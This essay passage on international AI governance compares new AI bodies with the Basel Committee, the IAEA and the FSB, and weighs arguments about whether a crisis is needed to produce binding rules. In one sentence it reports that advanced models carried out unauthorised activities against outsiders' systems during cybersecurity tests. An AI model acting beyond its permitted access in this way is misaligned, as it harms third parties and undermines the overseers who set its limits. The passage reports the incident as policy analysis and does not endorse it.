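In its first year, the Basel Committee agreed on how to divide responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between the country where the bank is based and the country where the branch operates, according to the BIS. This 1975 agreement is known as the Concordat. Neither the AI bodies nor anyone else has established such a principle for a model that one country's company builds and the rest of the world uses. The allies discovered this in June 2026, when Washington cut off Anthropic's newest models for everyone.

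Comparing the bodies at the same age also makes the AI bodies look better than they should. Cheap nuclear power arrived much later than Eisenhower expected, so the IAEA had little to inspect for several years, and its failures mattered less. AI developers release stronger models several times a year, so if an AI body takes thirteen years to agree on its main rule, the rule may apply to technology nobody uses any more.

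### Does AI governance need a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make the fullest case that it probably does. The lessons on WannaCry and COVID-19 come from this same Chatham House paper. They argue that better summits cannot end the deadlock because the main players want different things. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than limits on it. Companies also far outspend governments, since analysts expected the largest data-centre companies to invest $527 billion in 2026.

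They think a crisis could change this because leaders have to decide quickly and opponents find it harder to block them. They do not want a crisis, and they concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

Their own cases support the concession better than the main argument. Of the three they study, only the financial crisis led to strong international institutions. It hit all the major economies together, and regulators understood how it had spread. An AI crisis might well affect countries unequally. If an American model damaged Chinese banks, or a Chinese model damaged American ones, each government might conclude that it needed to win the race.

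The claim is also hard to disprove. It is only that governance "rarely" comes from foresight alone, so the Antarctic Treaty does not refute it. If the next crisis leads to nothing, someone can say that it was too small or came at a bad time. Events since the claim was published in March 2026 weakly support it. Martin reports that advanced models carried out unauthorised activities against outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute. Together with Mythos, these incidents alarmed many governments and led to a voluntary declaration, but no binding agreement.

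Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, draws a different lesson in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. He thinks the policy window that ChatGPT opened was too small for binding rules. Advocates had to describe dangers that did not exist yet, and when some of their warnings about AI and biological weapons looked premature, officials trusted them less. Regulation also brought immediate costs for benefits that lay in the future. Each attempt helped opponents to organise, as in California, where the safety bill SB 1047 failed in 2024. Testing institutes met much less resistance, and he thought they could build expertise and credibility to use when the next window opened.

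Two years later, he looks mostly right about the institutes. The American one survived a change of president and already had staff who could test models when Mythos alarmed officials in spring 2026. But politics affected the institutes more than he had hoped, as their new names and tasks show.

Leicht seems to have been too pessimistic about binding rules. California's later law on safety frameworks and the EU's duties for general-purpose models can both cost a company money, though neither applies worldwide. He accepts that his argument weakens if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because advocates would have no second opportunity to wait for.

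Some people take a middle position and think that bodies built early matter mainly because they help governments make use of a later crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree. They mostly recommend preparation, and want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, give AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, and develop ways to shut models down.

The nuclear case is the best evidence for this position. In 1986, experts could draft two conventions in five weeks because the agency had already published guidelines on the same subjects. The FSB grew out of an existing forum, and the Montreal Protocol built on a convention that had required no cuts. No suitable body existed when WannaCry struck, and it produced the weakest international result of the shocks that crossed borders.

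Existing institutions are clearly not enough, however. The IAEA existed during Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and WHO existed during COVID-19. The difference after Chernobyl in 1986 was that the IAEA also had a text close to what governments suddenly wanted. AI bodies would have less for governments to sign if a disaster happened soon. They have shared testing methods and a code of conduct, but the Paris summit never produced the common thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned in Seoul. The OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and a common framework for reporting incidents in 2025, but neither is binding.

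Weak bodies could even do harm if they let governments appear to be acting. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the civil society group GPD, describes something like this after the New Delhi summit. GPD noticed companies adopting the language of responsible AI while the host courted their investment, and wondered where real progress could happen next. There is little evidence that the AI bodies have displaced stronger ones, though, since the United States and China were not going to agree to a treaty anyway.

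On balance the third position fits the cases best, provided that "early" covers drafting as well as founding. It also does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. If governments prepare an incident convention and never need it, they will have wasted some officials' time, but they could lose years if they need one and have to start from nothing.

### How much weight the cases can bear

All these lessons rest on very few examples. Five conditions, each met or unmet, can combine in 32 ways, but the table above covers only six shocks. Many other rules would fit those six equally well. The conditions also come from the same cases that people use to illustrate them, so a good fit is weak evidence for them.

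The cases are not a random sample either. Chatham House chose its three because the responses differed, and calls its chapter "not a comprehensive crisis audit". Chernobyl and the ozone layer appear in almost every discussion because they led to famous treaties. The Basel Committee and the FSB make good comparisons partly because they lasted, whereas few people remember the committees that governments set up after a shock and then abandoned. Comparing new AI bodies with institutions that have lasted makes the AI bodies look worse than they may be.

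The cases also influenced one another. Three Mile Island helped prepare the response to Chernobyl, and the Chernobyl conventions left less to do after Fukushima. A fairer test would start with every serious accident in a few industries over several decades, including the forgotten ones, and only then look at what governments did.
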